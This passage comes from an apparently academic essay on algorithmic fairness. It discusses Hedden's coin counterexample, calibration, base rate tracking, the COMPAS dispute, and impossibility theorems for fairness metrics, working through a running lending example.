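That is harder to accept if the second draw happens to send only women to room A and only men to room B. Innocent men are then a third more likely to pay a fine than innocent women. The predictor still uses only the labels, so it is still fair in Hedden's causal sense. Under the principle of fair equality of chances, however, the fines are unfair to innocent men, even though their sex did not cause the difference. This is the earlier disagreement over whether "irrelevant" means "uncorrelated" or "without causal effect".

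Men and women had equal prospects before anyone received a coin, as a defender of Hedden might point out. But the expected error rates were also equal then, so by that standard the predictor would not have failed the ten metrics. The counterexample works only if one calculates the rates once people have their coins and rooms, and by then the innocent men have worse prospects.

It may help to judge predictions and the decisions based on them separately. Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, argues that the search for one formula that makes a whole decision procedure permissible is misguided. Predictions aim at accuracy and can be unfair by containing systematic errors about a group, while decisions allocate something and can be unfair by conflicting with principles of distributive justice. Beigang holds that these problems need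 different solutions. On this view, the coin predictor could be faultless even though the fines based on it are unjust.

Hedden would agree with most of this, but does not think the ten metrics become necessary for fairness when the focus shifts to decisions. Whether unequal rates harm a group depends on what happens to the people involved, which varies by use.

Some people, such as Bothmann and colleagues, would put all the unfairness in the second stage, arguing that a model cannot be unfair in itself because it makes no decisions and does nothing to anyone. Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, argue instead that models are subject to a standard of justice separate from the standards for decisions, and that the engineers who build them are responsible for meeting it. They reject both the view that engineers should care only about a model's performance and the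 view that engineers should build just societies. Their position seems right about a developer who collects hardly any data on one group and so sells a predictor that is much less reliable for its members. The developer has done something objectionable before any customer uses the product. But Lazar and Stone allow the norms of predictive justice to vary with the context, so their view doesn't supply a metric that every fair predictor has to satisfy.

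### Are people enough like coins?

*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) bases its reply to Hedden on a difference between coins and people. Anyone can find a coin's bias by tossing it many times, but a court can't release the same defendant repeatedly to see how often he reoffends, so developers have to look at what happened to other people who resemble him.

They explain the logic with an analogy about whales. Suppose somebody believes that a whale must be blue to be healthy, and a biologist finds a healthy red one. If there are two kinds of whale and the red one belongs to the first, being blue may still be necessary for health in the second. Similarly, Hedden's predictor uses information only about each person's own coin, so the example leaves open whether equal error rates are necessary for the far more common predictors that rely on data about other people.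 COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, is one of these, since its developers used data on thousands of defendants.

Viganò and colleagues also need a moral reason to separate the two kinds, and they find it in the principle that people should be treated as individuals. An insurer violates this principle if it bases a woman's premium on the accidents of other people her age instead of on her own driving record. The principle is pro tanto, meaning that other moral reasons can outweigh it. For example, an emergency doctor may rely on statistics about patients of the same race if doing so makes it more likely that this patient will live.

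However, relying on other people's data may be justified only if a further condition is met. Viganò and colleagues imagine an algorithm that raises the chance of preventing a serious wrong from 60 to 80 per cent. Some people would consider that improvement enough. Others would also require the harm from its mistakes to be proportionate between groups, which might mean satisfying equalized odds. Viganò and colleagues claim only that Hedden has given no reason to rule out any metric, not that they know which one is needed.

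Hedden's critics are right that a counterexample involving one kind of algorithm may not apply to another, but they seem to have drawn the line between the kinds in the wrong place. Hedden has a second version of the case, which works with any well-calibrated algorithm that predicts a behaviour such as defaulting on a loan, including one trained on data from thousands of other people. In this version, the people it scores are randomly assigned to two rooms. Depending on who ends up in which room, the algorithm can fail the same ten metrics without being unfair to anyone because of their room. The counterexample therefore also applies to algorithms trained on other people's data.

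A more promising distinction is between groups like the rooms and groups whose history has affected what the algorithm predicts. Hedden admits the difference. Nobody has oppressed people for being in room B, and being there does not affect how a coin lands. By contrast, northern landlords kept the lender's applicants in group B in the poorer town, where low wages make default more likely. Hedden's second version allows for unfairness in how people came to have their features, but that unfairness is unrelated to the rooms. Someone could therefore still maintain that equal error rates are necessary wherever injustice against a group has shaped the outcomes. Viganò and colleagues set this issue aside in a footnote, since their argument is about whose data a predictor uses.

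Hedden would probably reply that in such cases the injustice is in society rather than in the predictor, so the remedy may not be to change the predictor. Similarly, a congestion charge reduces traffic but burdens poorer drivers most, and a city can keep the charge and offset that burden by cutting income tax for low earners. Hedden concedes that the better remedy may be unavailable. A company that sells software to police departments can't cut taxes or pay reparations, and sometimes it ought to change a fair algorithm to reduce an injustice that nobody else will address. That would be a reason to equalise error rates in particular circumstances, even if fairness in prediction did not require it.

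### Does fairness require calibration?

The coin case does not rule out calibration within groups as a necessary condition of fairness, but it would not rule out some other conditions either, and Hedden says only that calibration is "perhaps" necessary. The argument for calibration is that without it, the same score is different evidence for different groups. If 80 per cent of people with a certain score repay in one group and 50 per cent in another, a lender who sees the score must also know the applicant's group to judge how likely repayment is. Hedden thinks this amounts to treating people differently because of their group. *Fairness*, a chapter on algorithmic bias, describes calibration as a way of treating like cases alike. Hellman agrees that equal predictive accuracy makes a score mean the same for each group, but regards this as relevant to what to believe and thinks it leaves open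 what to do.

Hardly anyone thinks calibration is sufficient for fairness. Suppose two thirds of one racial group and one third of another will reoffend, and a court gives everyone in the first group a score of 2/3 and everyone in the second a score of 1/3. The scores are perfectly calibrated within both groups, even though the court has judged each defendant by race alone.

Hedden also gives one reason to doubt that calibration is necessary. Suppose the coins are unlabeled, and we know only that everyone in room A has a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads and everyone in room B has a coin with a 0.3 chance. A calibrated predictor has to use the rooms, because a prediction of 0.2 for everyone would be too high for A and too low for B. If fairness requires predictors to be blind to group membership, it cannot also require calibration here. Hedden would give up blindness, but allows that this may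 be a dilemma in which every option is unfair in some respect. Anyone who thinks a fair court must never consider a defendant's race will be inclined to give up calibration instead.

Loi and Heitz (2021), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that fairness requires calibration in some uses but not in others. They adopt the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of discrimination, which requires, among other things, that treatment of the relevant type makes members of a socially salient group worse off than others or is motivated by hostility or contempt. They look for one case in which a lack of calibration meets this definition and one in which it does not.

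In the first case, Ann and Bob choose films with the help of a recommendation system. A film they enjoy is worth 1 to them, one they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. If p is the chance of enjoying a film, watching it is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so they should watch whenever p is above 0.5. The system estimates p accurately for Ann. If films are spread evenly over all values of p, she gains an average of 0.25 per film on offer by following this rule. If the system adds 0.2 to its estimates for Bob, up to a maximum of 1, he watches every film with a true chance above 0.3, and his average drops to 0.21. If the system makes this sort of mistake for men in general and not for women, it discriminates against men.

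Equal error rates would not have protected Bob. Loi and Heitz point out that men and women could receive the same number of bad recommendations even if the films wrongly recommended to men had a true chance of 0.1 and those wrongly recommended to women had a chance of 0.4. By the same formula, men would lose an average of 0.8 per bad recommendation and women 0.2.

The second case is a judge who decides on parole for men and women. Loi and Heitz assume that the only harm that counts is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. The judge uses different thresholds for the two groups to equalise their error rates, so the label "high risk" corresponds to different rates of reoffending among men and women. Since men and women who would not reoffend run the same risk of staying in prison, neither group is worse off, and by the definition there is no discrimination.

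The film example is convincing because the scores' errors harm the people who rely on them. The judge example proves less, because the underlying risk scores are calibrated and only the high-or-low label that the judge derives from them is not. Loi and Heitz argue that the label matters because it determines who stays in prison. But the requirement that a label be equally predictive for each group is predictive parity, which Hedden had already rejected as a necessary condition of fairness. Hedden also mentions different thresholds for different groups as a possible remedy for injustice. So the example contradicts a stronger thesis than the one Hedden defends. It also depends on the disputable view that different thresholds do not discriminate against women if women in general are no worse off. If the threshold is 0.5 for women and 0.6 for men, a woman with a risk of 0.55 stays in prison while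 a man with the same risk goes home.

Lippert-Rasmussen's *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* reaches a similar conclusion by analogy with hiring that involves no algorithm. People do not think that a lack of calibration in such hiring entails unfair bias, and it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. For instance, a firm might find that its interviewers' top mark predicts success better for graduates of some universities than of others. The firm would have a reason to improve its interviews, but few people would infer from this difference alone that it had wronged anyone.

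Hu attacks the argument for calibration more directly. The lender's score of 0.8 is calibrated in groups A and B, since 40 of 50 people with that score repay in A and 16 of 20 in B. Suppose those 20 people in B are ten women, all of whom repay, and ten men, six of whom repay. One of these women has a 0.8 chance of repaying when classified as a member of B, but a chance of 1 when classified as a woman in B. Classifying her by age or occupation would give further probabilities. Calibration within A and B therefore guarantees that the score means the same thing only if one has already decided that A and B are the relevant groups.

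Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it goes back to John Venn and Hans Reichenbach. Saying that the score is right "on average" doesn't solve it, because the question is which group's average applies to her. A developer can't solve it by calibrating the scores within every group either, because, as Hu points out, only a perfect predictor is calibrated for all groups. The people an imperfect system is wrong about form a group themselves, and the scores are not calibrated for that group.

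One could reply that calibration is needed only for race, sex and other groupings that matter socially, not for such contrived groups. Hu's argument allows this, but the reply changes the reason for wanting calibration. Race may matter because of how societies have treated people of different races, which has little to do with which group gives the best estimate of one woman's chance of repaying. The coin case doesn't require choosing a reference class, because each label shows the coin's own chance. The observation that people are not coins matters here, because predictors of human behaviour estimate chances from other people, and someone has to decide which other people count as similar.

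### Base rate tracking

The philosopher Benjamin Eva has proposed a different necessary condition. According to *Reevaluating COMPAS*, a workshop paper, Eva argued in 2022 that the weaker form of calibration, in which equal scores go with equal frequencies but need not match them, is not sufficient for fairness, and that base rate tracking is at least necessary. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, states the condition as follows: the difference between two groups' average risk scores should equal the difference between their base rates. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, write it as

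E_G(h) − μ_G = E_G′(h) − μ_G′, for every pair of groups G and G′,

where h is the risk score, E_G(h) is its average in group G, and μ_G is the group's base rate. The idea is that a system may treat groups differently only as far as they are relevantly different.

Scores can satisfy weak calibration and still exaggerate the difference between two groups. Suppose that, in both groups, people with a score of 0.9 have the outcome 60 per cent of the time and people with a score of 0.1 have it 40 per cent of the time. Weak calibration holds, because people with equal scores are equally likely to have the outcome whichever group they belong to. Suppose also that 80 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second have the higher score. The average scores are then 0.74 and 0.26, while the base rates are 0.56 and 0.44. The scores differ by 48 percentage points on average when the base rates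 differ by only 12, so members of the first group have good reason to complain.

A fully calibrated score cannot violate base rate tracking. If every score in a group matches the frequency of the outcome among the people with that score, the group's average score must equal its base rate, so both sides of the formula are zero. Stewart and colleagues prove this, and it follows that Hedden's case cannot refute base rate tracking. The average score is (12 × 0.75 + 8 × 0.125)/20 = 0.5 in room A and also 0.5 in room B, and both match the base rates. Hedden had mentioned a closely related condition in a footnote and remarked that nobody had discussed it yet.

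Whether the lender passes depends on how it scores the applicants it refuses. If it scores every approved applicant at 0.8 and every refused applicant at 0.11, the average score is about 0.46 in A and 0.25 in B. These averages differ by 0.21, but the base rates differ by 0.30, so the lender fails. If it instead scores refused applicants at 0.20 in A and 0.05 in B, the averages are 0.50 and 0.20, which differ by 0.30, and it passes.

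Eva divides the condition into two rules, that scores must not exaggerate the difference between groups and that they must not understate it. The lender's single score of 0.11 breaks only the second rule. Eva considers that rule equally well motivated, because a court's predictions would be unfair to women if women reoffended much less often than men and the predictions did not reflect this. In the lending example, the understatement favours B, the group with the worse history, and some people who would object to exaggeration will not object to this.

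It is also not entirely clear which formula is supposed to be necessary. Eva leaves open whether to compare differences or ratios, and the choice can change the verdict. Stewart and colleagues give an example in which everyone in one group scores 5/6 and the group's base rate is 2/3, while everyone in another group scores 1/2 and the base rate is 1/3. Each group's average score exceeds its base rate by 1/6, so the system passes in the original form, which compares differences. But the average is 1.25 times the base rate in the first group and 1.5 times in the second, so the system fails in the ratio form.

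A deeper objection is that base rates may be the wrong measure of the relevant differences between groups. Bothmann and colleagues propose imagining a world in which protected attributes such as ethnicity have no causal effects, adjusting the data to approximate it, and training and evaluating the model on the adjusted data. A lender following this proposal might score applicants in B as if landlords had never kept them out of the northern town. If they would then have repaid as often as applicants in A, the average scores would be equal, although the real base rates are 0.50 and 0.20. The lender would fail both base rate tracking and calibration on real data. People who find this lender fair will see a counterexample to both conditions, while defenders of either condition will say that the lender isn't fair. An example with coins can't settle this disagreement, because it is about who should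 bear the effects of past discrimination.

### Necessary in every case, or necessary here

Someone who says that equal error rates are necessary for fairness may mean that no system is fair without them, or that a particular system, given its purpose and what people have accepted about who has a claim to what, is fair only if its error rates are equal. Hedden's argument refutes the universal claim for ten metrics, at least for anyone who shares the causal understanding of unfairness. It does not refute the claim about a particular context, because nobody has accepted the relevant premises about the coins and rooms in his example.

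Suppose a lender and its regulator agree that only the ability to repay justifies a difference in people's chances of getting a loan, and that those chances must not otherwise differ between groups A and B. Equalized odds follows from these premises, by the earlier derivations from moral theories. If the lender's false positive rates are 0.20 for one group and 0.05 for the other, it has breached a necessary condition of fairness, and citing Hedden's rooms example would be no defence. The lender would have to reject a premise, for example by arguing that living in a town with a weak economy also justifies a refusal.

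Michelson (2023), in *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning*, recommends that developers first settle which area of social life a system belongs to, then list the harms it could do there, and only then choose a metric for each harm. Predicting reoffending and predicting medical need can pose the same mathematical problem, but the first concerns equal treatment before the law and the second concerns access to care. In some areas, comparing groups does not reveal the harm at all. In 2011, booksellers' pricing algorithms reacted to each other until a book on developmental biology cost more than $20 million on Amazon. If algorithms learned to keep prices high in this way, they would wrong every customer, even if all groups paid the same prices.

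Claims about a particular context are harder to refute than universal ones, which is partly a weakness. A defender can always say that a counterexample belongs to a different context, and keep narrowing her own until only the cases that suit her remain. To avoid this, she needs to justify the context's boundary without mentioning the metric. The whale argument would be worthless if biologists could identify the second kind of whale only by the fact that it is unhealthy when it isn't blue.

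Once a metric's scope is limited in this way, a counterexample has to be a fair system that falls within that scope but violates the metric. Hertweck and colleagues' example of the sick children qualifies, because it met the conditions under which the rule required statistical parity, and parity would still have done only harm.

Fairness metrics are then necessary only in the sense that the AI Ethics Impact Group's other indicators are, which apply only to those who have accepted the plan behind them. An auditor who reports that a lender has failed to meet a necessary fairness metric should therefore also state the premises that make it necessary, so that the lender and its applicants can dispute them.

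## What follows when fairness metrics cannot all be satisfied?

A regulator can easily accept premises that require several metrics to be equal across groups. It may want approved applicants to be equally likely to repay in every group, so that an approval means the same thing for everyone. It may also want people who would repay to have the same chance of a loan in every group, and likewise for people who would default. The lender in the earlier example has equal positive predictive values and equal true positive rates, but its false positive rates are 0.20 and 0.05. No lender with the same applicants could equalise all three unless it made no mistakes. Researchers proved results of this kind in 2016 and 2017, after a public argument about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending.

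### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants in Broward County, Florida. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, reports that among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white ones to be labelled "high risk". Honenberger, Ola and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, later recalculated the error rates from records ProPublica had published, counting scores of 5 or more as high risk.

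| Mistake | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| "High risk" label, among people who did not reoffend | 49% | 26% |
| "Low risk" label, among people who did reoffend | 29% | 49% |

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong metric. People with a high-risk label were about equally likely to reoffend whether they were black or white, so a judge could read the label the same way for everybody. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked both claims on the records of 6,150 defendants and found both correct. The scores were approximately calibrated and satisfied predictive parity when the threshold for "high risk" was 4 or higher. The error rates differed between black and white defendants across the whole range of thresholds, including 7, which some of ProPublica's critics preferred.

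*This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) attributes part of the dispute over COMPAS to a lack of clarity about how people were assessing fairness. That explains why the two sides misunderstood each other at first, but they still disagreed once they had named their metrics and knew that COMPAS could not have satisfied both.

### Why the false positive rates have to differ

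The reason is arithmetic. In a group of N people with a base rate of repayment p, pN would repay a loan and (1 − p)N would default.

- The lender approves a share TPR of those who would repay, which makes TPR × pN true positives.
- Among approved applicants, a share PPV repay and a share 1 − PPV default. For each true positive there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, which makes TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV in all.
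- The false positive rate is this number divided by the (1 − p)N people who would default.

N cancels, which leaves the identity that Chouldechova published:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

For group A this gives 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B it gives 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.05. Only the first factor, the odds that an applicant would repay, differs between the groups. It is four times as large for A, so A's false positive rate is also four times as large. More careful or more impartial loan officers could not have changed this ratio while keeping the other two rates equal across the groups.

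The lender can still choose which rate to leave unequal.

| What the lender does | TPR in A and B | PPV in A and B | FPR in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its present decisions | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.20 and 0.05 |
| Lends to 12 more people in B who would default | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.80 and 0.50 | 0.20 and 0.20 |
| Lends to about 12 people in A instead of 50 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.05 and 0.05 |

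Other pairs of metrics can also be satisfied together if another measure is allowed to differ between groups. Garg and colleagues show that statistical parity and predictive parity are compatible if the true positive rates are inversely proportional to the base rates. If the lender made only 20 loans in each group and 80 per cent of them were repaid, it would approve 16 of the 20 people in B who would repay but only 16 of the 50 in A.

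The identity only partly explains the racial gap in COMPAS's false positive rates. In Chouldechova's data, 51 per cent of black and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. With equal predictive values and equal true positive rates, those base rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. ProPublica's figure was 1.9. The true positive rates also differed, because COMPAS identified a larger share of reoffenders among black defendants than among white defendants, and this difference was not mathematically necessary.

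### The theorem for scores

COMPAS produces scores, which a court may use without any threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for this case in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They consider three conditions. The first is calibration within groups. The second, balance for the positive class, requires that people who have the outcome get the same average score in each group. The third, balance for the negative class, requires the same for people who do not have the outcome. Scores can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

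The proof takes a few lines. Let y be the average score of people in a group who would repay, and x the average score of those who would default. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in the whole group equals its base rate p. That average is also (1 − p)x + py, so

(1 − p)x + py = p, and therefore x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, the factor p/(1 − p) differs too, and the equation can hold for both groups only if 1 − y is zero. Then y is 1 and x is 0, so everyone who would repay scores 1 and everyone who would default scores 0.

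Suppose the lender uses its calibrated scores, which are 0.80 for approved applicants in both groups and, for refused applicants, 0.20 in A and 0.05 in B. Scores are nearly balanced for people who would repay, averaging 0.68 in A and 0.65 in B. But people who would default average 0.32 in A and about 0.09 in B.

The theorem applies whether the scores come from a loan officer or an algorithm, and whether or not the method uses group membership. Equal base rates are one of its exceptions, but one way to meet all three conditions in that case is to give everybody the same score, which is useless for deciding who gets a loan. Hedden's coin rooms also show that equal base rates alone do not guarantee that all three conditions are met.

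### Four claims that cannot all be true

Neither result mentions what anyone ought to do. To get from them to a conclusion about fairness, someone has to add that the metrics are necessary for it. The following claims are then inconsistent:

- Lending is fair only if positive predictive values are equal across groups.
- Lending is fair only if true and false positive rates are equal across groups.
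- The groups' base rates differ, and nobody can predict repayment perfectly.
- Some way of lending to these groups is fair.

Anyone can consistently hold three of these, but not all four. A lender that refuses everybody is a technical exception, because its error rates are equal and it has no approved applicants whose predictive values could differ. Erman, Furendal and Möller's *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility* describes unequal base rates and imperfect prediction as background conditions of the conflict. Both are facts about a population at a particular time.

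One could give up the last claim and accept that no lender can be fair to these applicants. Kleinberg and colleagues come close to this view when they write that almost any assignment of risk scores is open to natural criticisms of bias. But a fair assignment can still be open to criticism, because the criticism may be mistaken. The conclusion that every such lender is unfair follows only if both metrics are necessary for fairness.

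This position is coherent, and in some cases it may be right. If past discrimination has left one group much poorer, perhaps nobody can lend fairly until someone has put that right. But the position gives a lender very little guidance. Under it, a lender with the rates in the example and a lender who rejects everyone in B out of spite are both unfair. Judging the spiteful lender to be worse requires degrees of unfairness, which a list of necessary conditions does not provide.

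The AI Ethics Impact Group does not let people offset one indicator against another, so it would face this problem if it adopted both metrics. In a population like the lender's, it would have to say that the criterion of fair lending could not be met, or remove one of the indicators.

### Giving up a metric

Many philosophers instead deny that one of the metrics is necessary for fairness. If the coin case is persuasive, fair lending does not require equal error rates, so its requirements no longer conflict.

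The theorems do not favour either metric. Northpointe called the difference in error rates a "natural consequence" of applying unbiased scores to groups with different distributions of risk. That is correct given predictive parity, but a tool with equal error rates would likewise have unequal predictive values as a natural consequence of the same base rates. A gap is not acceptable just because it follows from the base rates. Green notes that machine learning models typically satisfy sufficiency by default, which makes it convenient to keep but gives a defendant in jail no reason to prefer it.

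Chouldechova shows how unequal error rates can lead to unequal sentences. If a court adds a fixed period to the sentence of everyone labelled high-risk, then among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences is that period multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With an extra year and the rates that Honenberger and colleagues calculated, black defendants who would not reoffend serve nearly three months longer on average than white ones. Someone who gives up equal error rates has to explain why this difference is fair, or say that it is unfair, but not because of a fault in the prediction.

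Giving up one metric also may not be enough. *Yet another impossibility theorem in algorithmic fairness* (2023) argues that in realistic circumstances any algorithm that satisfies counterfactual fairness violates both equalized odds and predictive parity. Counterfactual fairness requires, roughly, that a person would have got the same prediction if she had belonged to another group. A regulator who had dropped equalized odds would still have to choose between counterfactual fairness and predictive parity.

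Defrance and De Bie's *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions* identifies which sets of common fairness metrics can be satisfied at the same time. These results help people avoid requiring combinations that are impossible. They do not settle which set to choose, because a regulator may reasonably prefer two metrics that matter to applicants over three that don't.

### What a trade-off presupposes

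People often describe the choice between metrics as a trade-off, and Kleinberg and colleagues use the word in their title. Calling it a trade-off presupposes that the metrics are not strictly necessary for fairness. A country that requires visitors to have both a passport and a visa will not admit someone with two passports and no visa. Likewise, if fair lending requires both equal predictive values and equal error rates, a lender that narrows one gap by widening the other still has an unfair system.

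Trade-offs make sense if each gap counts against a system but other considerations can outweigh it. The lender could reduce the gap in false positive rates from 15 points to 10 by making four more loans to people in B who would default. But the positive predictive value in B would then fall from 0.80 to 0.67, creating a 13-point gap in a measure on which the groups had been equal. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much each gap matters and how badly a default hurts the four borrowers.

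One could still call the metrics "necessary" for perfect fairness and say that smaller gaps bring a system closer to it. This view is reasonable and probably what many people mean. Someone who holds it still has to weigh the gaps when comparing two imperfect systems, just as someone who treats them as pro tanto reasons does.

Several researchers use software to calculate a Pareto frontier, the set of systems that cannot improve on one measure without getting worse on another. Buijsman values this work but points out that it doesn't settle which of these systems to choose. Loi and Christen go further by scoring each algorithm on six moral principles and weighting the scores by how likely each principle is to be true. Buijsman objects that there are no clear rules for setting the scores or the weights, and that people may find it harder to choose between abstract principles than between false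 positives and false negatives in a particular application.

If fairness metrics are pro tanto reasons, which count even when they are outweighed, a metric that is not satisfied can still create an obligation. A doctor who breaks a promise to meet a friend because a patient needs her has done the right thing, but she still owes her friend an apology. A court that accepts unequal false positive rates for good reasons may likewise owe something to people in the group with the higher rate, such as a quicker appeal. If the unequal rates were never a reason against the system, the court owes them nothing on that account.

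### Comparing similar people

Beigang (2023), in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, tries to keep both metrics by calculating them after matching, a method researchers use when they cannot run a randomised trial. They pair people from the two groups who are alike in other respects, drop everyone without a partner, and compare the groups that remain.

In the lending example, suppose that 60 per cent of northerners and 10 per cent of southerners would repay, and that 80 per cent of approved applicants in each town repay, whatever their group. These assumptions fit all the earlier totals. To keep the numbers whole, suppose there are five times as many applicants. Group A then has 400 northerners and 100 southerners, while B has 100 northerners and 400 southerners. Matching by town keeps 100 northerners and 100 southerners from each group and drops the other 600 people. The table covers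 the matched members of one group, since the figures are the same for both.

| | North | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched people | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Would repay | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Approved, would repay | 48 | 8 | 56 |
| Approved, would default | 12 | 2 | 14 |

In both groups, the true positive rate is now 56/70 = 0.80, the positive predictive value is 56/70 = 0.80, and the false positive rate is 14/130, or about 0.11. The lender passes every test, which is possible because matching has made the base rates equal, at 0.35, and equal base rates are one of the theorem's exceptions.

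The result depends on the decision to match by town. To match, the analyst dropped 600 people, mostly A's surplus northerners and B's surplus southerners. If northern landlords kept group B in the south, they shaped that distribution, and a critic will say that the analyst removed the effect of the injustice before looking for unfairness. Like the moral theories, Beigang's method therefore needs a premise about which differences between people may justify a difference in treatment.

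Honenberger and colleagues describe Beigang's view as implying that, with perfect matching, any truly unfair system would fail both metrics to the same extent. That seems too strong. Suppose a lender approves every matched northerner in A, a random half of those in B, and no southerners. The positive predictive value is 0.60 in both groups, but the true positive rate is 60/70 in A and 30/70 in B. Matching makes it possible to satisfy both metrics, but an auditor would still have to check each one.

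Honenberger and colleagues also tried matching on the COMPAS data. They drew 1,000 pairs of black and white defendants with the same sex, age, number of prior convictions and charge. The difference in false positive rates fell from 22 percentage points to 8, the difference in false negative rates from 20 to 6, and the difference in predictive values from 5 to 3. The conflict became much smaller but did not disappear. The matched sample was also unrepresentative: 20 per cent of the matched defendants had more than one prior conviction, compared with 51 per cent of the original defendants. And if the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, matching on prior convictions hides some of the racial bias that ProPublica was looking for.

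Other causal approaches reconcile metrics in a similar way. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) uses the legal idea of business necessity to place predictive parity and statistical parity on one spectrum. The appropriate metric moves from statistical parity toward predictive parity as a business may legitimately rely on more of the differences between groups. This is useful because it ties the choice of metric to a question lawyers already debate, though they still have to decide which differences a business may rely on.

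*Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* (2022) proves that some classifier can satisfy causal versions of both predictive parity and equalized odds if group membership has no average effect on the outcome. This condition replaces the original theorem's condition of equal base rates. In the earlier example, it holds for the language communities but fails if landlords kept people in B out of the prosperous town.

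### Changing what surrounds the decision

Green thinks the dilemma looks inescapable because researchers examine only the moment of decision. A perfectly accurate risk assessment would satisfy both separation and sufficiency, yet courts using it would still detain a larger share of black defendants. This is because discrimination has created conditions in which they are more likely to commit crimes. Green therefore rejects both the defence of COMPAS on grounds of predictive parity and attempts to balance the metrics.

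Green draws on egalitarian philosophers and legal scholars to recommend two kinds of reform. One reduces the disparities that precede a decision, and the other reduces the harm to people who get an unfavourable one. In American college admissions, for example, governments could distribute school funding more equally and create more ways to live comfortably without a degree. In the lending case, a government could invest in the southern town, or protect borrowers so that a default no longer ruins them.

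These reforms affect the mathematical conflict differently. If investment raised repayment in B to the level in A, the lender could in principle equalise all its rates. Protection for borrowers would leave every number in Chouldechova's identity unchanged, but the numbers would matter less. The word "escape" therefore describes what investment might achieve better than what protection does, though applicants might care more about protection.

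One objection to Green is that a judge has to decide about a defendant soon, and a lender cannot end a town's poverty. Green can reply that courts and legislatures also choose whether to use predictions to detain people, and that endless work on the metrics makes this practice look settled. That reply is reasonable where legislators are concerned, but it does not help the lender decide what to do about its error rates while the town is still poor.

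### How nearly equal can the rates be?

The conflict might be less serious in practice because few people require rates to be exactly equal. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which scores can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. But "nearly" can cover a wide range, and the theorem's statement does not quantify it.

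In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values that are arithmetically possible for two groups, using steps of one percentage point. Across all pairs of base rates, they found 3,640 combinations when the groups had to have equal values on these metrics, and 199,314 when the values could differ by up to 10 points. With a margin of 5 points, they found feasible combinations where base rates differed by up to 10 points, and in some cases 20. Feasible combinations were most numerous where both base rates were close to 50 per cent, so the COMPAS population, with base rates of 51 and 39 per cent, should be one of the easier cases.

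They then examined 32 combinations of prediction task and social group in five real data sets. In 29, they could select some share of the people so that all three metrics were nearly equal across groups. One of the failures was a Ukrainian school examination in German, where the base rates were 27 per cent for rural pupils and 9 per cent for urban ones. In a task about New Yorkers' travel times, the base rates of the racial groups differed by slightly more but were nearer to 50 per cent. There, they could make the metrics nearly equal when selecting anywhere from 5 to 55 per cent of the people.

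These results show that suitable selections exist, but not that anyone can make them. Bell and colleagues searched for the selections using the real outcomes, which a lender does not yet know when it decides. They leave open how to find a model that makes such a selection from the information available in advance.

The lender, for example, could bring all three gaps down to about 10 points without changing anything in A by approving six more people in B, two who would repay and four who would default. But only 4 of the 80 people it refused in B would repay, so finding two of them while approving only four defaulters would take much better predictions than it has.

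The lender could also pass more easily by making only 15 loans in A, of which 12 are repaid, and 5 in B, of which 4 are repaid.

| Metric | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 12/50 = 0.24 | 4/20 = 0.20 | 0.04 |
| False positive rate | 3/50 = 0.06 | 1/80 = 0.0125 | 0.0475 |
| Positive predictive value | 12/15 = 0.80 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0 |

Every gap is now below 5 points, although the lender refuses 54 people who would repay, up from 14. Bell and colleagues welcome the fact that selecting fewer people can make the metrics easier to reconcile, and this is good news for a school with only a few places in a tutoring programme. But when a lender approves hardly anyone, its true and false positive rates are close to zero for every group, so neither rate can differ much between groups. The false positive rate in A is still nearly five times the rate in B.

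Allowing some tolerance also changes the condition that people claim is necessary for fairness. A system can meet the condition that rates differ by less than 5 points without meeting the condition that they are equal. Replacing the stricter condition with the looser one can remove the inconsistency, but that alone doesn't justify the change. Chance variation justifies some tolerance for gaps in a sample, but it doesn't justify this change, because the theorems also apply to the real rates in the population.

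Escaping the conflict requires accepting some real differences as too small to make a system unfair. Bell and colleagues sensibly recommend choosing the acceptable margin in advance, in consultation with the people concerned and experts in the field. The same margin will not suit every use. Few people would mind if a film recommendation service made mistakes 4 percentage points more often for one group than for another. But if a court assesses 10,000 people who would not reoffend in each of two groups, the same gap means that 400 more people in one group than in the other are wrongly labelled high-risk.

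## Can an indicator be both a necessary condition and part of an average?

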